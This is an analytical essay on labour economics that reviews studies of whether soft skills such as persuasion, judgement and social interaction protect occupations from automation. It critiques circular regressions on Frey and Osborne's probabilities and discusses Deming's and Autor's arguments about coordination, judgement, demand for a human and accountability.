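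One result in their table conflicts with the usual reading of the study, and they do not discuss it. They split the occupations in half by hard skill degree. In the half with fewer hard skills, a soft skill degree ten points higher went with a probability of automation 5.6 points higher. The negative coefficient for hard skills among the occupations with the most soft skills is the same finding in reverse, because the two degrees add up to 100% and both calculations use practically the same 444 occupations. A likely explanation is that this group combines professions such as teaching with low-paid service jobs, for which employers ask mainly for attitudes and which Frey and Osborne often considered automatable.

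### Comparing single advertisements

Skill degrees force soft and hard skills to trade off against each other, so Colombo and colleagues also counted the skills in each of 1.3 million advertisements. Every advertisement received the probability of its occupation. Each additional skill of a given kind went with the following difference:

| One more skill of this kind | Difference in automation probability |
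|---|---|
| Social interaction | −4.2 points |
| Social media and online communication tools | −3.2 points |
| Technical computing, such as programming | −2.5 points |
| Thinking | −2.3 points |
| Non-digital hard skills | −0.7 points |
| Attitudes and values | −0.2 points (not distinguishable from zero) |

Both soft and hard skills are associated with lower probabilities of automation here, and the reduction is about as large for a programming skill as for a thinking skill. The pattern seems to have less to do with whether a skill is soft than with skilled jobs, whose advertisements list more requirements of most kinds. Controlling for education, which was possible for about 880,000 advertisements, hardly changed the figures for thinking and social interaction, but the figure for attitudes became slightly positive, at 0.9 points for each attitude mentioned. That fits the British finding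 that employers ask for politeness and punctuality in lower-paid jobs.

### Hard and soft skills as substitutes

Colombo and colleagues then tested whether the association between hard skills and automation depends on how many soft skills an advertisement lists. They added an interaction term, the number of hard skills multiplied by the number of soft skills. Its coefficient was small but positive, between 0.001 and 0.003, for every combination they tried. They concluded that hard and soft skills are substitutes in their relationship with automation.

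A made-up equation shows what this means:

Probability = 0.70 − 0.01 × Hard − 0.04 × Soft + 0.002 × Hard × Soft

| | No hard skills | Five hard skills |
|---|---|---|
| No soft skills | 70% | 65% |
| Five soft skills | 50% | 50% |

Listing five hard skills is associated with a probability of automation five percentage points lower when the advertisement lists no soft skills, but with no difference when it lists five soft skills. Similarly, in the Italian data, hard skills are associated with clearly lower probabilities in advertisements with few soft skills, but this association disappears or reverses in advertisements with many.

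This result does not show that an employer could accept one kind of skill in place of the other, which is what economists usually mean by substitutes. It may arise only because a probability cannot fall below zero, and many of Frey and Osborne's are already close to it. If advertisements with many soft skills are mostly for occupations with such low probabilities, additional hard skills can lower the probability only slightly. A linear regression will then produce a positive interaction, however the two kinds of skill work together in practice.

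### How much of the result Frey and Osborne had built in

Frey and Osborne calculated their automation probabilities from nine O*NET ratings, and high ratings for social skills such as persuasion tend to lower the probability. If Italian employers ask for social skills in the same occupations that O*NET rates highly for persuasion, a regression will show that advertised social skills go with low probabilities, even if machines are very good at persuading people.

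The Italian study does not test whether machines lack a given skill, because its results would not change if machines acquired that skill. If a company released a program tomorrow that negotiated better than any person, Frey and Osborne's probabilities and the study's coefficients would all stay the same.

The detailed results are consistent with the regression partly recovering the score's own inputs. The soft skills with clear negative coefficients are thinking and social interaction, which are closest to what Frey and Osborne called creative and social intelligence. Languages, attitudes and the application of knowledge have no counterpart among the nine ratings, and none of them had a negative coefficient distinguishable from zero. Technical computing skills are an exception, since none of the nine ratings measures them directly. They could still be related to the score indirectly, for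 example if programmers' jobs rate highly for originality.

The circularity is only partial, because Italian employers wrote the advertisements independently of O*NET's American ratings for skills such as persuasion. The advertisements also correspond only loosely to those ratings. If they measured the nine ratings accurately, a suitable model could reproduce the automation probabilities almost exactly. Education, experience, region, industry and the overall soft skill degree accounted for only 31% of the variation in probabilities between occupations. Replacing the overall degree with the detailed kinds of skill raised this to 36%.

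The Technology Policy Institute's *Applying Machine Learning Tools on Web Vacancies for Labour Market and Skill* summarises a version of the study presented in February 2018, which had found soft skills negatively related to automatability. The summary calls this "unsurprising" because soft skills depend on context and are therefore hard to automate. Frey and Osborne had reasoned the same way when they chose their ratings, which is a simpler reason to expect the result and makes it easy to mistake their assumption for a discovery.

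### A claim about differences within occupations

Colombo and colleagues write in a footnote that their result for single advertisements "holds within occupation". If this were true, a loan officer whose employer asks for teamwork would be safer from automation than one whose employer does not.

The design cannot show this. Every advertisement for a loan officer has the same probability of automation, 0.98, whether it lists no social skills or five, so there is no variation within the occupation for skills to explain. If the regression had included a separate control for each occupation, those controls would have predicted the probability perfectly and every skill would have had a coefficient of zero. In fact, the regression accounted for only 17–19% of the variation, and the controls it lists are for region and sector.

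The footnote bases its claim partly on "clustering" the standard errors by occupation. Clustering was the right choice, because without it the calculation would treat 1.3 million advertisements as independent evidence about a few hundred probabilities. But it changes only the margin of error, and the comparison is still between occupations.

Differences in wording within an occupation make the skill counts vary while the automation probability stays the same, which pulls the coefficients towards zero. The gap between occupations that ask for many social skills and those that ask for few is therefore probably larger than 4.2 points per skill.

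### American scores for Italian jobs

Colombo and colleagues also had to assume that automation affects each occupation in Italy as Frey and Osborne predicted for the United States. They defend this assumption by noting that economists often apply American estimates to other advanced economies, and that these economies all use the same technology.

The assumption is reasonable for what a machine can do, since a program that assesses loans in Ohio can probably be adapted for Milan. It is weaker for what the job involves, because an Italian bank may divide work among its staff differently, and Italian and American occupation codes do not match exactly. Random mismatches would weaken the measured relationship between skills and scores. Systematic mismatches, such as Italian clerks spending more time with customers than American clerks do, could bias it in either direction.

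Despite these problems, the study shows that Italian employers ask for thinking and social skills more often in the occupations that Frey and Osborne considered hard to computerise, even compared with other occupations that have similar education and experience requirements. Requests for attitudes do not follow this pattern. The wording of advertisements therefore gives information about the kind of work in an occupation, much of which is lost in an overall soft-skill score. The study has no data on whether machines can do that work.

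### The same comparison across the European Union

Pouliakas (2021), in *Artificial intelligence and job automation*, carried out a similar study for Cedefop, the EU's agency for vocational training. It used online advertisements collected across the EU between July 2018 and July 2020. Pouliakas sorted the requirements into 39 work activities from O*NET, such as "thinking creatively" and "coaching and developing others", rather than into soft and hard skills. For each of 379 occupations, he recorded whether its advertisements mentioned each activity.

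Many of these activities occur together, which makes it hard to separate their effects. Pouliakas therefore used the Lasso, a form of regression that penalises large coefficients and sets the least useful ones to zero, which shortens the list of predictors. He ran it on Frey and Osborne's probabilities and, separately, on Webb's patent-based scores for AI, software and robots. The table gives some of the results. A coefficient of −0.19 in the first column means that the probability of automation is 19 percentage points lower in occupations whose advertisements mention the activity.

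| Work activity mentioned | Frey and Osborne's probability | Webb's AI score |
|---|---|---|
| Communicating with people outside the organisation | −0.19 | dropped |
| Coaching and developing others | −0.18 | dropped |
| Communicating with supervisors, peers or subordinates | −0.15 | +0.07 (not significant) |
| Guiding and motivating subordinates | −0.14 | dropped |
| Thinking creatively | −0.11 | +0.08 |
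| Judging the qualities of things, services or people | −0.11 | dropped |
| Resolving conflicts and negotiating | dropped | −0.08 (weak evidence) |
| Selling to or influencing others | +0.13 (not significant) | −0.10 (weak evidence) |
| Assisting and caring for others | +0.08 | dropped |
| Checking information against standards | +0.11 | +0.09 |

The first column broadly agrees with the Italian results, but it comes from the same score and has the same circularity. The circularity does make it possible to check the advertisements against a known answer. "Assisting and caring for others" is one of Frey and Osborne's nine ratings, so a good measure of caring should have a negative coefficient, but the coefficient here is positive.

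Pouliakas offers the plausible explanation that the phrases the software filed under this heading mostly concern helping customers, while hospitals and care homes often recruit nurses and carers through other channels. Negotiation, another of the nine ratings, dropped out altogether. Advertisements apparently leave out some of the interpersonal work that matters most to the question of automation.

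Pouliakas also repeated the analysis with O*NET's own ratings and, for a smaller set of activities, with an Italian survey of workers. These sources confirmed that guiding subordinates, judging qualities, thinking creatively and teaching are associated with a lower probability of automation. They did not confirm the results for coaching or for either kind of communication, which include the largest interpersonal coefficients in the table. The evidence is therefore stronger for leadership and judgement than for communication, the soft skill employers ask for most.

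Finally, Pouliakas trained several models to predict from the advertised activities whether an occupation's probability of automation was 0.7 or higher. The best were correct about 70% of the time but missed many of the high-risk occupations. Models that used O*NET's ratings were correct 77–78% of the time. Pouliakas takes this as a sign that experts and workers describe jobs better than advertisements do. That may be true, but O*NET's ratings have an advantage in predicting Frey and Osborne's probabilities, which come from O*NET.

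*Automation risk in the EU labour market*, an earlier paper by the Cedefop researchers Branka, Pouliakas and Kvetan, proposed a less circular design. They planned to use only the occupations that Frey and Osborne's experts had labelled by hand, and to estimate directly how those labels relate to advertised skills. This would have removed the nine O*NET ratings from the calculation, but the labels would still have reflected the experts' beliefs about soft skills. The preliminary findings were much the same, with creativity, leadership and interpersonal communication among the skills that seemed safe from automation. Pouliakas later used Frey and Osborne's finished probabilities instead, partly because 18 of the 70 labelled occupations had no match in the European data.

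### Automatability judged from patents and news

Josten and Lordan (2022), in *Automation and the changing nature of work*, took their skills from O*NET rather than from advertisements, but their measure of automation doesn't depend on O*NET's ratings. They built the measure in an earlier study, starting from 216 occupations that David Autor and David Dorn had classed as non-automatable. They searched Google Patents and Google News for each occupation's name together with "robot", "automation" or "artificial intelligence". If they found both many patents and press reports of successful trials, they reclassified the occupation as automatable. By this standard, the share of jobs that had recently become automatable ranged from 21% in Finland to 57% in Greece.

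They left out the occupations that Autor and Dorn had classed as automatable. Autor and Dorn had based their classification on ratings of routine, manual and abstract tasks, so it would have been related to O*NET's skill ratings by construction. Without those occupations, the measure does not assume that persuasion or judgement protects an occupation from automation. If inventors had filed many patents for working machines that negotiate, the measure could have classed occupations that depend on negotiation as automatable.

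The researchers still had to judge how many patents were enough. Searching for an occupation's name can also mislead, because a patent that mentions nurses and robots may describe a machine that carries linen and does none of the nurse's work with patients.

Josten and Lordan matched the classification to 2.7 million records from the European Labour Force Survey for 2013 to 2016 and used Lasso regressions to relate automatability to O*NET's ratings of abilities and skills. The ability ratings accounted for 97% of the variation and the skill ratings for 84%. They conclude that abilities and skills explain almost everything about which jobs have become automatable.

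A more likely reason for the close fit is that there are few occupations and many ratings. Everyone in the same occupation has the same automation label and the same ratings, so the 2.7 million records contain no more information than a list of the occupations. The survey uses a level of the international classification that has only 130 occupations, and the researchers had excluded some of those. A regression on two ratings can nearly always reproduce the labels of three occupations exactly, even if the labels are random, and a regression on about 50 ability ratings can come close for perhaps a hundred occupations.

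The fit also improves with the number of predictors, as this explanation would suggest. A third regression, with only three broad factors and their interactions, accounted for 42%. The Lasso drops predictors to guard against overfitting, but it kept 26 of the 35 skills.

The individual coefficients differ in sign, even for similar skills. A negative coefficient means that the skill is associated with less automation.

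| Type of skill | Less automation | More automation |
|---|---|---|
| Interpersonal | Coordination (−6.0), instructing (−2.8), service orientation (−0.9), persuasion (−0.8) | Managing personnel (+2.3), negotiation (+2.0), speaking (+1.2), active listening (+0.6) |
| Thinking and judgement | Monitoring performance (−4.7), critical thinking (−3.2), complex problem-solving (−0.6) | Judgement and decision-making (+2.8), active learning (+1.6) |

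Social perceptiveness had a coefficient of zero. Josten and Lordan suggest that skills requiring a two-way exchange, such as instructing and persuading, are safe from automation, but negotiation, which also requires one, has the opposite sign. They say that critical thinking is safe because it involves passing judgement and making decisions, yet O*NET's "judgement and decision making" skill is associated with more automation.

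Coefficients often have mixed signs when predictors overlap heavily and there are few cases. Occupations that need persuasion usually need negotiation too, so the regression can separate the two only through the handful of occupations where they differ, and a few unusual jobs can decide the signs. The reported significance levels are weak evidence that the signs are right, because standard errors that round to 0.000 suggest the calculation treated 2.7 million people as independent cases.

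The three-factor regression is easier to trust. It condenses O*NET's ratings into "people" (dealing with others), "brains" (abstract thinking) and "brawn" (physical work). Higher brains scores were associated with clearly less automation (−0.070) and higher brawn scores with more (+0.032). Higher people scores were associated with slightly more automation (+0.009), although the interaction between people and brains was negative (−0.002).

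Josten and Lordan conclude that jobs combining people and brains are safer from automation. The signs of the coefficients support this, but the interaction between people and brains is tiny. On these rounded figures, and with average brawn, dealing with people is associated with less automation only where the brains factor exceeds about 4.5. If the factors are in standard deviations, as is usual, hardly any job scores that high.

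The result for interpersonal work also varied by country and was negative in 13 of the 25. The automation labels were the same everywhere, so the differences come only from each country's mix of jobs. When the automation score does not assume that interpersonal work is safe, such work is associated with much weaker protection than abstract thinking is.

### Whether the sign changes for generative AI

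No study seems to have repeated the Italian comparison using advertised soft skills and a score designed for generative AI. Several studies have made similar comparisons, but their findings differ on which soft skills are associated with exposure.

In *Towards the Terminator Economy* (2024), the same Italian researchers, Colombo, Mercorio and colleagues, built a new index of each occupation's exposure to AI. They had three small open language models rate how well AI, including image processing and robots, could perform each of 19,281 O*NET tasks, then averaged the ratings for each occupation. They compared the index with O*NET's skill ratings rather than with skills from job advertisements. The index was negatively correlated with Frey and Osborne's probabilities.

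In a regression that compared similar occupations, cognitive skills were associated with higher exposure (a coefficient of +5.7), as were problem-solving and management skills (+3.2). Social skills were associated with lower exposure (−3.1). The 2018 study had found that both thinking and social skills were associated with lower exposure.

The result for social skills depends on what the regression holds constant. When Colombo and colleagues simply plotted their new index against older measures of interpersonal work, the correlation was positive. So jobs that involve dealing with people are more exposed on average, probably because they also involve a lot of reading, writing and analysis. They look less exposed only when compared with similar jobs that need the same cognitive skills.

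Circularity can also recur in a new form. Two of the models rated the task of teaching procedures to staff 2 out of 5, and the third rated it 3. One model's explanation was that the task needs human interaction, but nobody tested whether an AI system could teach the class. Colombo and colleagues describe the negative sign for social skills as expected.

*Artificial intelligence and the changing demand for skills in the labour market* (Green, 2024), an OECD paper, uses job advertisements from ten countries over about a decade to 2022. Its exposure score reflects progress in AI generally, and the data come almost entirely from before ChatGPT's release. In highly exposed occupations, employers asked for at least one management skill in 72% of advertisements and at least one social skill in more than half, so a request for social skills does not indicate that a job is unexposed.

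Green also compared similar workplaces that differed in their exposure. Demand for cognitive skills fell in the more exposed workplaces, and demand for emotional and communication skills fell less, though all the changes were small. Green's *Artificial intelligence and the changing demand for skills in Canada* (2024) made the same comparison for Canada and found rising demand for social and language skills. By contrast, *How Generative AI Adoption Alters the Demand for Cognitive and Social Skills* (Gulati, Marchetti and colleagues, 2025), which used more recent American data, found that the share of social skills fell slightly in roles that began to require generative AI.

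The next table sets the main comparisons side by side. "Lower" means that the skills go with a lower automation or exposure score.

| Automation score | Source of the skills | Thinking skills | Interpersonal skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frey and Osborne | Italian advertisements | Lower | Lower |
| Frey and Osborne | EU advertisements | Lower | Mostly lower, but higher for caring |
| Patents and news | O*NET | Mixed (lower for "brains") | Mixed (slightly higher for "people") |
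| Webb's AI patents | EU advertisements | Higher for creative thinking | Weakly lower for selling and negotiating |
| Ratings by small language models | O*NET | Higher | Lower among similar jobs |
| *GPTs are GPTs* | O*NET | Lower for critical thinking | Higher for speaking and listening |

The last two rows seem to contradict each other, perhaps because the studies measured different things. O*NET classifies speaking and active listening as basic skills, alongside reading and writing, and uses "social skills" only for abilities such as persuasion, negotiation and coordination. If Colombo and colleagues followed that division in their 2024 study, they counted speaking and listening as cognitive skills. Both sets of results would then show that putting things into words is exposed to automation. Only the 2024 study would have a result for persuasion, since Eloundou and colleagues left it out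 of their comparison.

Job advertisements rarely distinguish between types of communication skill. "Excellent communication skills" can mean writing clear e-mails or persuading a reluctant client. If a researcher counts the phrase as one skill, whether its correlation with automation scores is positive or negative will depend on which meaning is more common.

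## The arguments that soft skills are hard to automate

Economists have five main reasons for thinking that machines would have trouble with persuasion or judgement. Several automation scores, including the IMF's index and EPOCH, are built on the assumption that one or more of these reasons is correct.

| Argument | Why soft skills would be safe | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge | People follow rules they cannot state, so nobody can program them | Machines that learn without stated rules |
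| Coordination | Social skill makes it cheaper to divide work among colleagues | Ways of working that need fewer human colleagues |
| Judgement | Automation removes predictable work and leaves open-ended decisions | Machines that predict well, in firms that reorganise decisions around them |
| Demand for a human | Customers want a person to do the work | A change in what customers want or will pay for |
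| Accountability | Somebody has to answer for the decision | A change in law or custom, or one person answering for many machine decisions |

The argument from tacit knowledge would fail if machines became capable enough. The arguments from coordination and judgement depend on how employers organise work as well as on what machines can do. People's preference for dealing with other people, and the need for a person to be accountable, could protect jobs even if machines did the work better.

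### Tacit knowledge

The oldest argument applies Polanyi's observation about unspoken knowledge to dealing with others:

1. People read and respond to one another using knowledge they cannot put into words.
2. A computer can do a task only if a programmer can write down the steps.
3. Computers therefore cannot do work that depends on reading people.

Deming (2017) gives a strong version of the argument that soft skills are hard to automate in *The Growing Importance of Social Skills in the Labor Market*. He argues that dealing with people takes what psychologists call theory of mind, the ability to work out what others think and feel from how they behave. People do this unconsciously, using a skill that evolved over thousands of years. If he is right, a programmer trying to automate negotiation would learn little from interviewing good negotiators, because they do not know how they read other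 people.

Machine learning makes step 2 false. Autor (2022), who helped develop the theory of routine tasks two decades earlier, explains why with the example of a chair. A definition that requires four legs and a back leaves out stools, while a looser one lets in tables. Nobody has found a rule that works, but a system trained on enough labelled pictures can recognise chairs accurately without being given one. The rules it uses are still tacit, because the system cannot explain them to us.

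Autor wrote that he found it harder to say what AI cannot do than what it can. He still expected people to keep an advantage in judgement, communication and emotional intelligence, because he assumed that artificial general intelligence was decades away. His forecast therefore depends on the pace of research and no longer on Polanyi's point. He made it in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT's release, and described common-sense reasoning as beyond the most advanced AI of the time, but language models now do a good deal of it.

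A weaker version of the argument still holds, because a system that learns from examples needs records of people using the skill. A bank may have recordings of millions of customer calls, and it can check which customers complained again. It has almost no record of what a branch manager noticed in a colleague's face before deciding to put off some bad news. On this version, soft skills used in writing or on recorded calls become easier to automate first, and the rest stay hard to automate only as long as nobody records them.

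### Coordination

Deming's main contribution is an explanation of why social skills are valuable. He treats teamwork as trade. Two countries can both gain if each makes what it is relatively good at and they exchange the results, and two colleagues can do the same with tasks. Colleagues lose some of that gain because they have to explain, agree on and hand over the work, but people with better social skills lose less. Time in meetings is part of the loss in this model, so if two people produce the same amount, the one who spends more time in meetings has the lower social skill.

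The simplest version has two workers who must complete a range of tasks, numbered from 0 to 1. The tasks are in order, from the one at which worker 1 has the greatest advantage to the one at which worker 2 does. Worker 1's productivity at task i, divided by worker 2's, is

γ(i) = (A₁ ÷ A₂) × exp(θ(1 − 2i))

A₁ and A₂ are the workers' general cognitive skills, and θ measures how much their relative strengths vary from task to task. If θ is 0, the better worker is better at every task by the same ratio, so the two have no reason to trade tasks.

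Each worker also has a social skill S between 0 and 1. When they trade, only a fraction S* = S₁ × S₂ of the work's value survives the handover. Workers keep a task for themselves if the loss from trading it would exceed the gain, and the share of tasks they keep is

Share not traded = −ln(S*) ÷ θ

Suppose two bank advisers have equal general ability, but one is better at credit analysis and the other at dealing with clients. Deming illustrates the model with S* = 2/3, which means a third of the value is lost in each trade, and with θ = 1 and θ = 2. Each adviser is up to 2.7 times as productive as the other at their best task when θ is 1, and up to 7.4 times when θ is 2. The last column below shows the gain over working alone, which is exp((θ + ln S*)² ÷ 4θ) − 1 for two equally able workers under his wage equation.

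| θ | S* | Tasks each adviser specialises in | Tasks both do for themselves | Gain over working alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2/3 | 29.7% | 40.5% | 9.2% |
| 1 | 1 (no loss) | 50% | 0% | 28.4% |
| 2 | 2/3 | 39.9% | 20.3% | 37.4% |
| 2 | 1 (no loss) | 50% | 0% | 64.9% |

Moving from S* = 2/3 to perfect communication raises output by about 18% when θ is 1 and 20% when θ is 2. Deming interprets a high θ as non-routine work, in which there is no single best approach, so social skills should raise pay more in such jobs. They should also raise pay more for more able workers, who have more to trade. That would fit the extra pay Deming and Kahn found where employers ask for both cognitive and social skills.

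This model explains why firms value social skills, but it cannot show that machines lack them, because labour is its only input. Deming instead supports that claim by appealing to the idea of tacit knowledge, writing that computers are "still very poor at simulating human interaction".

#### American jobs from 1980 to 2012

Deming rated each occupation's social skills by averaging four O*NET skills: coordination, negotiation, persuasion and social perceptiveness. He then split the occupations at the median for social skills and again at the median for mathematics.

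| Type of occupation | Change in share of US employment, 1980–2012 |
|---|---|
| High social, high maths | +7.2 points |
| High social, low maths | +4.6 points |
| Low social, high maths | −3.3 points |
| Low social, low maths (the remainder) | −8.5 points |

A shortage of qualified workers does not seem to explain the decline of mathematical jobs with little social contact, which include many in science and engineering. A shortage should have pushed up pay, but real hourly wages in those jobs rose by only about 6% over the period, compared with about 26% in jobs that needed both mathematical and social skills.

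He also compared people aged 25 to 33 in two surveys that followed young Americans into work. In the earlier group, who mostly reached that age in the late 1980s and early 1990s, people one standard deviation more sociable than average were 0.7 percentage points more likely to work full time. In the later group, observed between 2004 and 2012, the difference was 3.0 points. Among full-time workers, the wage gain associated with sociability rose from 2.0% to 3.7%, while the gain associated with cognitive test scores fell from 20.3% to 15.1%, which was still about four times the gain for sociability.

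The surveys measured social skill crudely. The earlier one asked people how shy or outgoing they were, and the later one used two questions about extroversion, which is not the same as working well with others. The comparison also showed little sign that social and cognitive skills pay more in combination, although Deming found this in a larger sample from the earlier survey.

Employment and pay are real outcomes, so this evidence avoids the circularity of a regression on Frey and Osborne's score. Social jobs did well over three decades as computers spread through offices. By Deming's estimates, trade, offshoring and the shift towards services explain some, but not all, of the pattern. The data end ten years before ChatGPT, and computers then could not take a colleague's place in a conversation.

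#### When AI joins the team or replaces it

Deming's model can be extended to an AI agent by treating it as another worker. With S* = 2/3, two equally sociable advisers each have a social skill of 0.82. Suppose one adviser replaces the other with an equally able AI agent that never misunderstands a request and so has a social skill of 1. When θ is 1, the remaining adviser hands over 40% of the tasks instead of 30%, and a 1% improvement in the adviser's own social skill raises output by 0.40% instead of 0.30%. On this reading, AI teammates would make social skills more valuable.

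The result depends on the assumption that each person is equally good at trading with every partner. The models of international trade that Deming adapted let trade costs differ for each pair of countries, and a person's skill at working with an AI agent may well differ from their skill at working with people. Working with an agent takes clear instructions and careful checking. A shy adviser who writes precisely could be excellent at it, and persuasion and tact would matter only with the remaining human colleagues.

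AI could also remove the reason to trade. If it helps each adviser most with their weakest tasks, their abilities become more alike and θ falls. A fall from 2 to 1 cuts the gain from working together from 37.4% to 9.2%. Once θ is below about 0.41, neither adviser is more than 1.5 times as productive as the other at anything. The loss from handing work over then exceeds any possible gain, so both do everything themselves and their social skills have no effect on output. If AI instead made each adviser even better at their speciality, θ would rise and social skills would be worth more.

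Deming suggests that in consulting, health care, teaching and legal work, the worker and the customer produce the result together, and that social skills matter there as long as the worker has to adapt the result to the client's needs. Even if AI made teams smaller or let an adviser work without colleagues, the work with clients would remain, unless clients were content to work out what they need with the AI directly.

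### Judgement

In *The Growing Importance of Decision-Making on the Job* (2021), Deming also argues that machines increasingly outperform people at any task that can be scripted in advance. As machines take over these tasks, a growing share of the work left to people consists of decisions that nobody could have scripted. For example, when a bank introduced software that processed images of cheques, the routine processing jobs disappeared. The jobs that dealt with exceptions, such as customers who were repeatedly overdrawn, became more complex and gave staff more freedom to decide.

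#### Decisions in job advertisements

Deming's evidence comes partly from job advertisements. He searched them for terms such as "decision-making", "problem-solving", "judgment" and "prioritizing", and weighted the advertisements to match the actual mix of occupations in each year. The share of American jobs that required decision-making rose from 6% in 1960 to 34% in 2018. Most of the increase occurred within occupations. In the more recent data, 22% of advertisements that required no experience asked for decision-making, compared with 50% of those that required five years.

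The long-term trend is less certain than the two percentages suggest. The advertisements up to 2000 come from three newspapers, where employers paid for space and so had reason to be brief. Those from 2007 onwards come from Burning Glass's online collection, so some of the rise could be due to longer advertisements. However, nearly half of the rise came after 2007, when the source stayed the same. The word list also includes "goals" and "planning", which could appear in an advertisement for a job that has strict sales targets and involves few decisions.

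Pay data support the trend independently of the wording. Managers and related occupations received 15% of all American pay in 1960 and 32% in 2018. Deming also compared three generations of workers up to the age of 40. Working in an occupation ten percentiles higher in decision-making was associated with 2.2% higher pay for the generation first surveyed in the 1960s, 3.1% for the next and 5.7% for the one surveyed from 1997.

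These results suggest that demand for decision-making grew as computers spread, but they do not show that computers caused the growth. Deming's explanation also assumes that machines can do only scripted work. He drops this assumption when he considers AI, and his model is then much less reassuring.

#### Experience as a sample of past cases

In that model, a worker facing a decision predicts how each possible action would turn out, based on similar cases they have seen. The worse the prediction, the more output they lose:

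Expected squared error = ((N − n) ÷ n) × σ² × E[ρ²]

N is the number of situations that could arise, and n is the number the worker has met. σ² measures how much outcomes differ between situations and is close to zero in routine work. ρ is the correlation between how well a situation turns out and whether the worker has met it. E[ρ²], the expected value of ρ², is large if, for example, the worker has seen mostly successes or mostly failures.

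Experienced advisers are worth paying for because they have seen many cases, but a machine can draw on far more. Deming notes that AI systems are essentially prediction technologies, and that their effect could be greatest in the occupations where experience has mattered most. His model therefore implies that jobs requiring a lot of judgement may be particularly exposed to AI, which is the opposite of what people usually conclude from his findings.

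People keep an advantage if the machine's data are unrepresentative or leave out something the person can see, and this can outweigh a very large difference in the amount of data. Suppose there are a million possible loan cases, and a bank's system has learned from 100,000 of them, with ρ = 0.05. Its expected squared error is 9 × 0.0025 × σ², or 0.0225σ². An adviser who had seen a random sample of 44 cases would predict about as well. No adviser's experience is a random sample, though, because advisers learn how a loan turned out only if the bank granted it, and the bank's database has the same gap.

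Autor adds that AI's decisions should be compared with the ones people actually make. He says the evidence suggests that people are unreliable at high-stakes decisions, so he is not convinced by the common view that AI cannot make such decisions because it is unaware of their context.

#### Prediction and judgement

The economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb use "judgement" more narrowly than employers do. They use it to mean deciding how much each outcome matters, as distinct from predicting what will happen. As Deming summarises their view, AI substitutes for human prediction and complements human judgement.

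Suppose a bank would earn £600 from a loan if the customer repays and lose £8,000 if the customer defaults. Lending is worthwhile if the probability of default is below 600 ÷ 8,600, or 7.0%. If a machine predicts a 5% risk for this customer, the bank should lend. But somebody may decide that a default also does harm that the accounts leave out, such as a family losing its home, and that the true cost is £12,000. The threshold then falls to 4.8%, and the bank should refuse. The machine's prediction is the same in both cases, but the decision changes because a person valued the outcome differently.

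Cheaper predictions make this kind of judgement more useful because there are more decisions to apply it to. However, much of what employers call judgement is prediction, including the skill in Deming's model. A loan adviser who can tell which applicants will repay is making a prediction. If Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb are right, an employer who advertises for "good judgement" may want the prediction that AI replaces, the judgement that AI makes more valuable, or both.

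The number of people who exercise judgement also depends on how the bank organises it. Head office can decide once what a default costs and apply that figure to every application in the country. Judgement would still be human and would matter more than before, but a small committee would exercise it instead of thousands of advisers. If the bank lets each adviser weigh the customer's circumstances, many more people keep that part of the job. A machine could also learn the valuations from enough past decisions, although it would copy whatever values those decisions reflected.

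Autor and Thompson (2026), in *Beyond Job Displacement*, argue that automation's effect on an occupation's pay depends on which tasks it removes. If it removes the simpler tasks, the remaining work takes more expertise, so fewer people can do it and pay rises. If it removes the most complex tasks, more people can do the remaining work and pay tends to fall, even though productivity has risen. For example, software that computes repayment schedules leaves a bank adviser with the harder work, while software that assesses lending risk may leave mainly the job of explaining the result.

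In an essay for *Noema* magazine, Autor describes a hopeful version of the second change, in which AI could guide people with some relevant knowledge through high-stakes decisions now reserved for doctors, lawyers and other elite experts. He presents this as a possibility, not a forecast. People would still make the decisions, but by Autor and Thompson's reasoning, the ability to make them would become less scarce, which would lower the pay of the experts who have it now.

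### Demand for a human

A customer may want a person to do the work however well a machine could do it. Autor argues that caregiving, coaching, advising and selling are poor targets for automation partly because personal attention from another human being is "intrinsically part of the service". A lonely patient who wants company, for example, wants someone to choose to spend time with them. In its strongest form, this argument holds no matter how much machines improve, because the customer is buying a person's attention, which a machine cannot provide.

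Some preferences for a person are of a different kind. Some patients prefer a doctor because they believe the doctor is more accurate, and they may change their minds if they see evidence that the machine is better. Others want somebody who will adapt the service to them, which a machine might also learn to do. Experiments can tell the two kinds of preference apart by testing whether people still choose a person when they know the machine does the job equally well.

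Price matters too. If the work is equally good either way, a customer will choose a person only if

value placed on having a person > cost of the person − cost of the machine

Suppose an hour with a bank adviser costs £40 and a chatbot does the same work for £2. A customer who would pay £20 extra for a person will still use the chatbot, because the adviser costs £38 more. As machines get cheaper, this difference approaches the full cost of the adviser's time. Many of the bank customers who switched to cash machines presumably had nothing against tellers. But for a large mortgage, £38 is a small part of the total cost, so even a mild preference for a person may be enough to make the customer choose the adviser.

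Low wages can also keep people in work. Autor points out that machines able to do many service jobs may cost more than the workers who do them now. He adds that most adults can learn the core tasks of these jobs with modest training, so the jobs generally pay little even when demand for them is growing. A preference for human carers could therefore protect many jobs that remain poorly paid. However, Autor expects rising wealth and changing tastes to keep creating demand for new kinds of human work, as they have in the past.

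Employees may also prefer that a person handle some management tasks. They might accept a rota from a computer but want a person to tell them that they have lost their job. Customers don't pay extra for this, so the preference protects managers' jobs from automation only if employees would otherwise leave, work less hard or resist the change.

### Accountability

When a decision harms someone, law or custom usually requires a person to explain it, put it right or be punished for it. Because a machine cannot be sued or dismissed and cannot feel shame, many people infer that a person must keep making decisions that could harm someone, however good the machine's advice is.

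That inference is incomplete, because the person or company responsible for a decision need not be the one that makes it. Companies are already responsible for what their equipment does. Autor lists issuing credit and detecting fraud among the decisions that AI was already taking over from managers and professionals in 2022. A customer who is wrongly refused a loan can complain to the bank, and the bank's liability is much the same whether an adviser or a program refused it.

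The argument is stronger when a worker owes the customer reasons for a decision. Someone who has to justify a decision must understand it. This is difficult when the decision comes from an AI system because, as Autor observes, these systems can seldom state the rules they have learned. A judge who could say only that the software recommended prison would not have given a reason for the sentence. Better predictions would not solve this problem, but systems that could reliably explain their decisions would reduce it.

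The EU's General Data Protection Regulation of 2016 is an example of such a requirement. It gave people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if these have legal or similarly significant effects. Its preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. The right has exceptions, such as when the customer gives explicit consent or the decision is necessary for a contract. In those cases the customer can still ask for a person to step in and can contest the result. A bank that relies on one of these exceptions therefore needs staff to review disputed cases but does not need an adviser to decide every application.

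Legal protection of this kind has little to do with soft skills. An engineer who must certify that a bridge is safe uses a hard skill but has the same protection as a judge. Licences for doctors and lawyers similarly restrict who may do the work, whether a task calls for empathy or memory. Because many soft-skilled occupations are licensed, a study that compares soft-skill requests with jobs lost to AI could find that these occupations are safer even if soft skills are not the reason.

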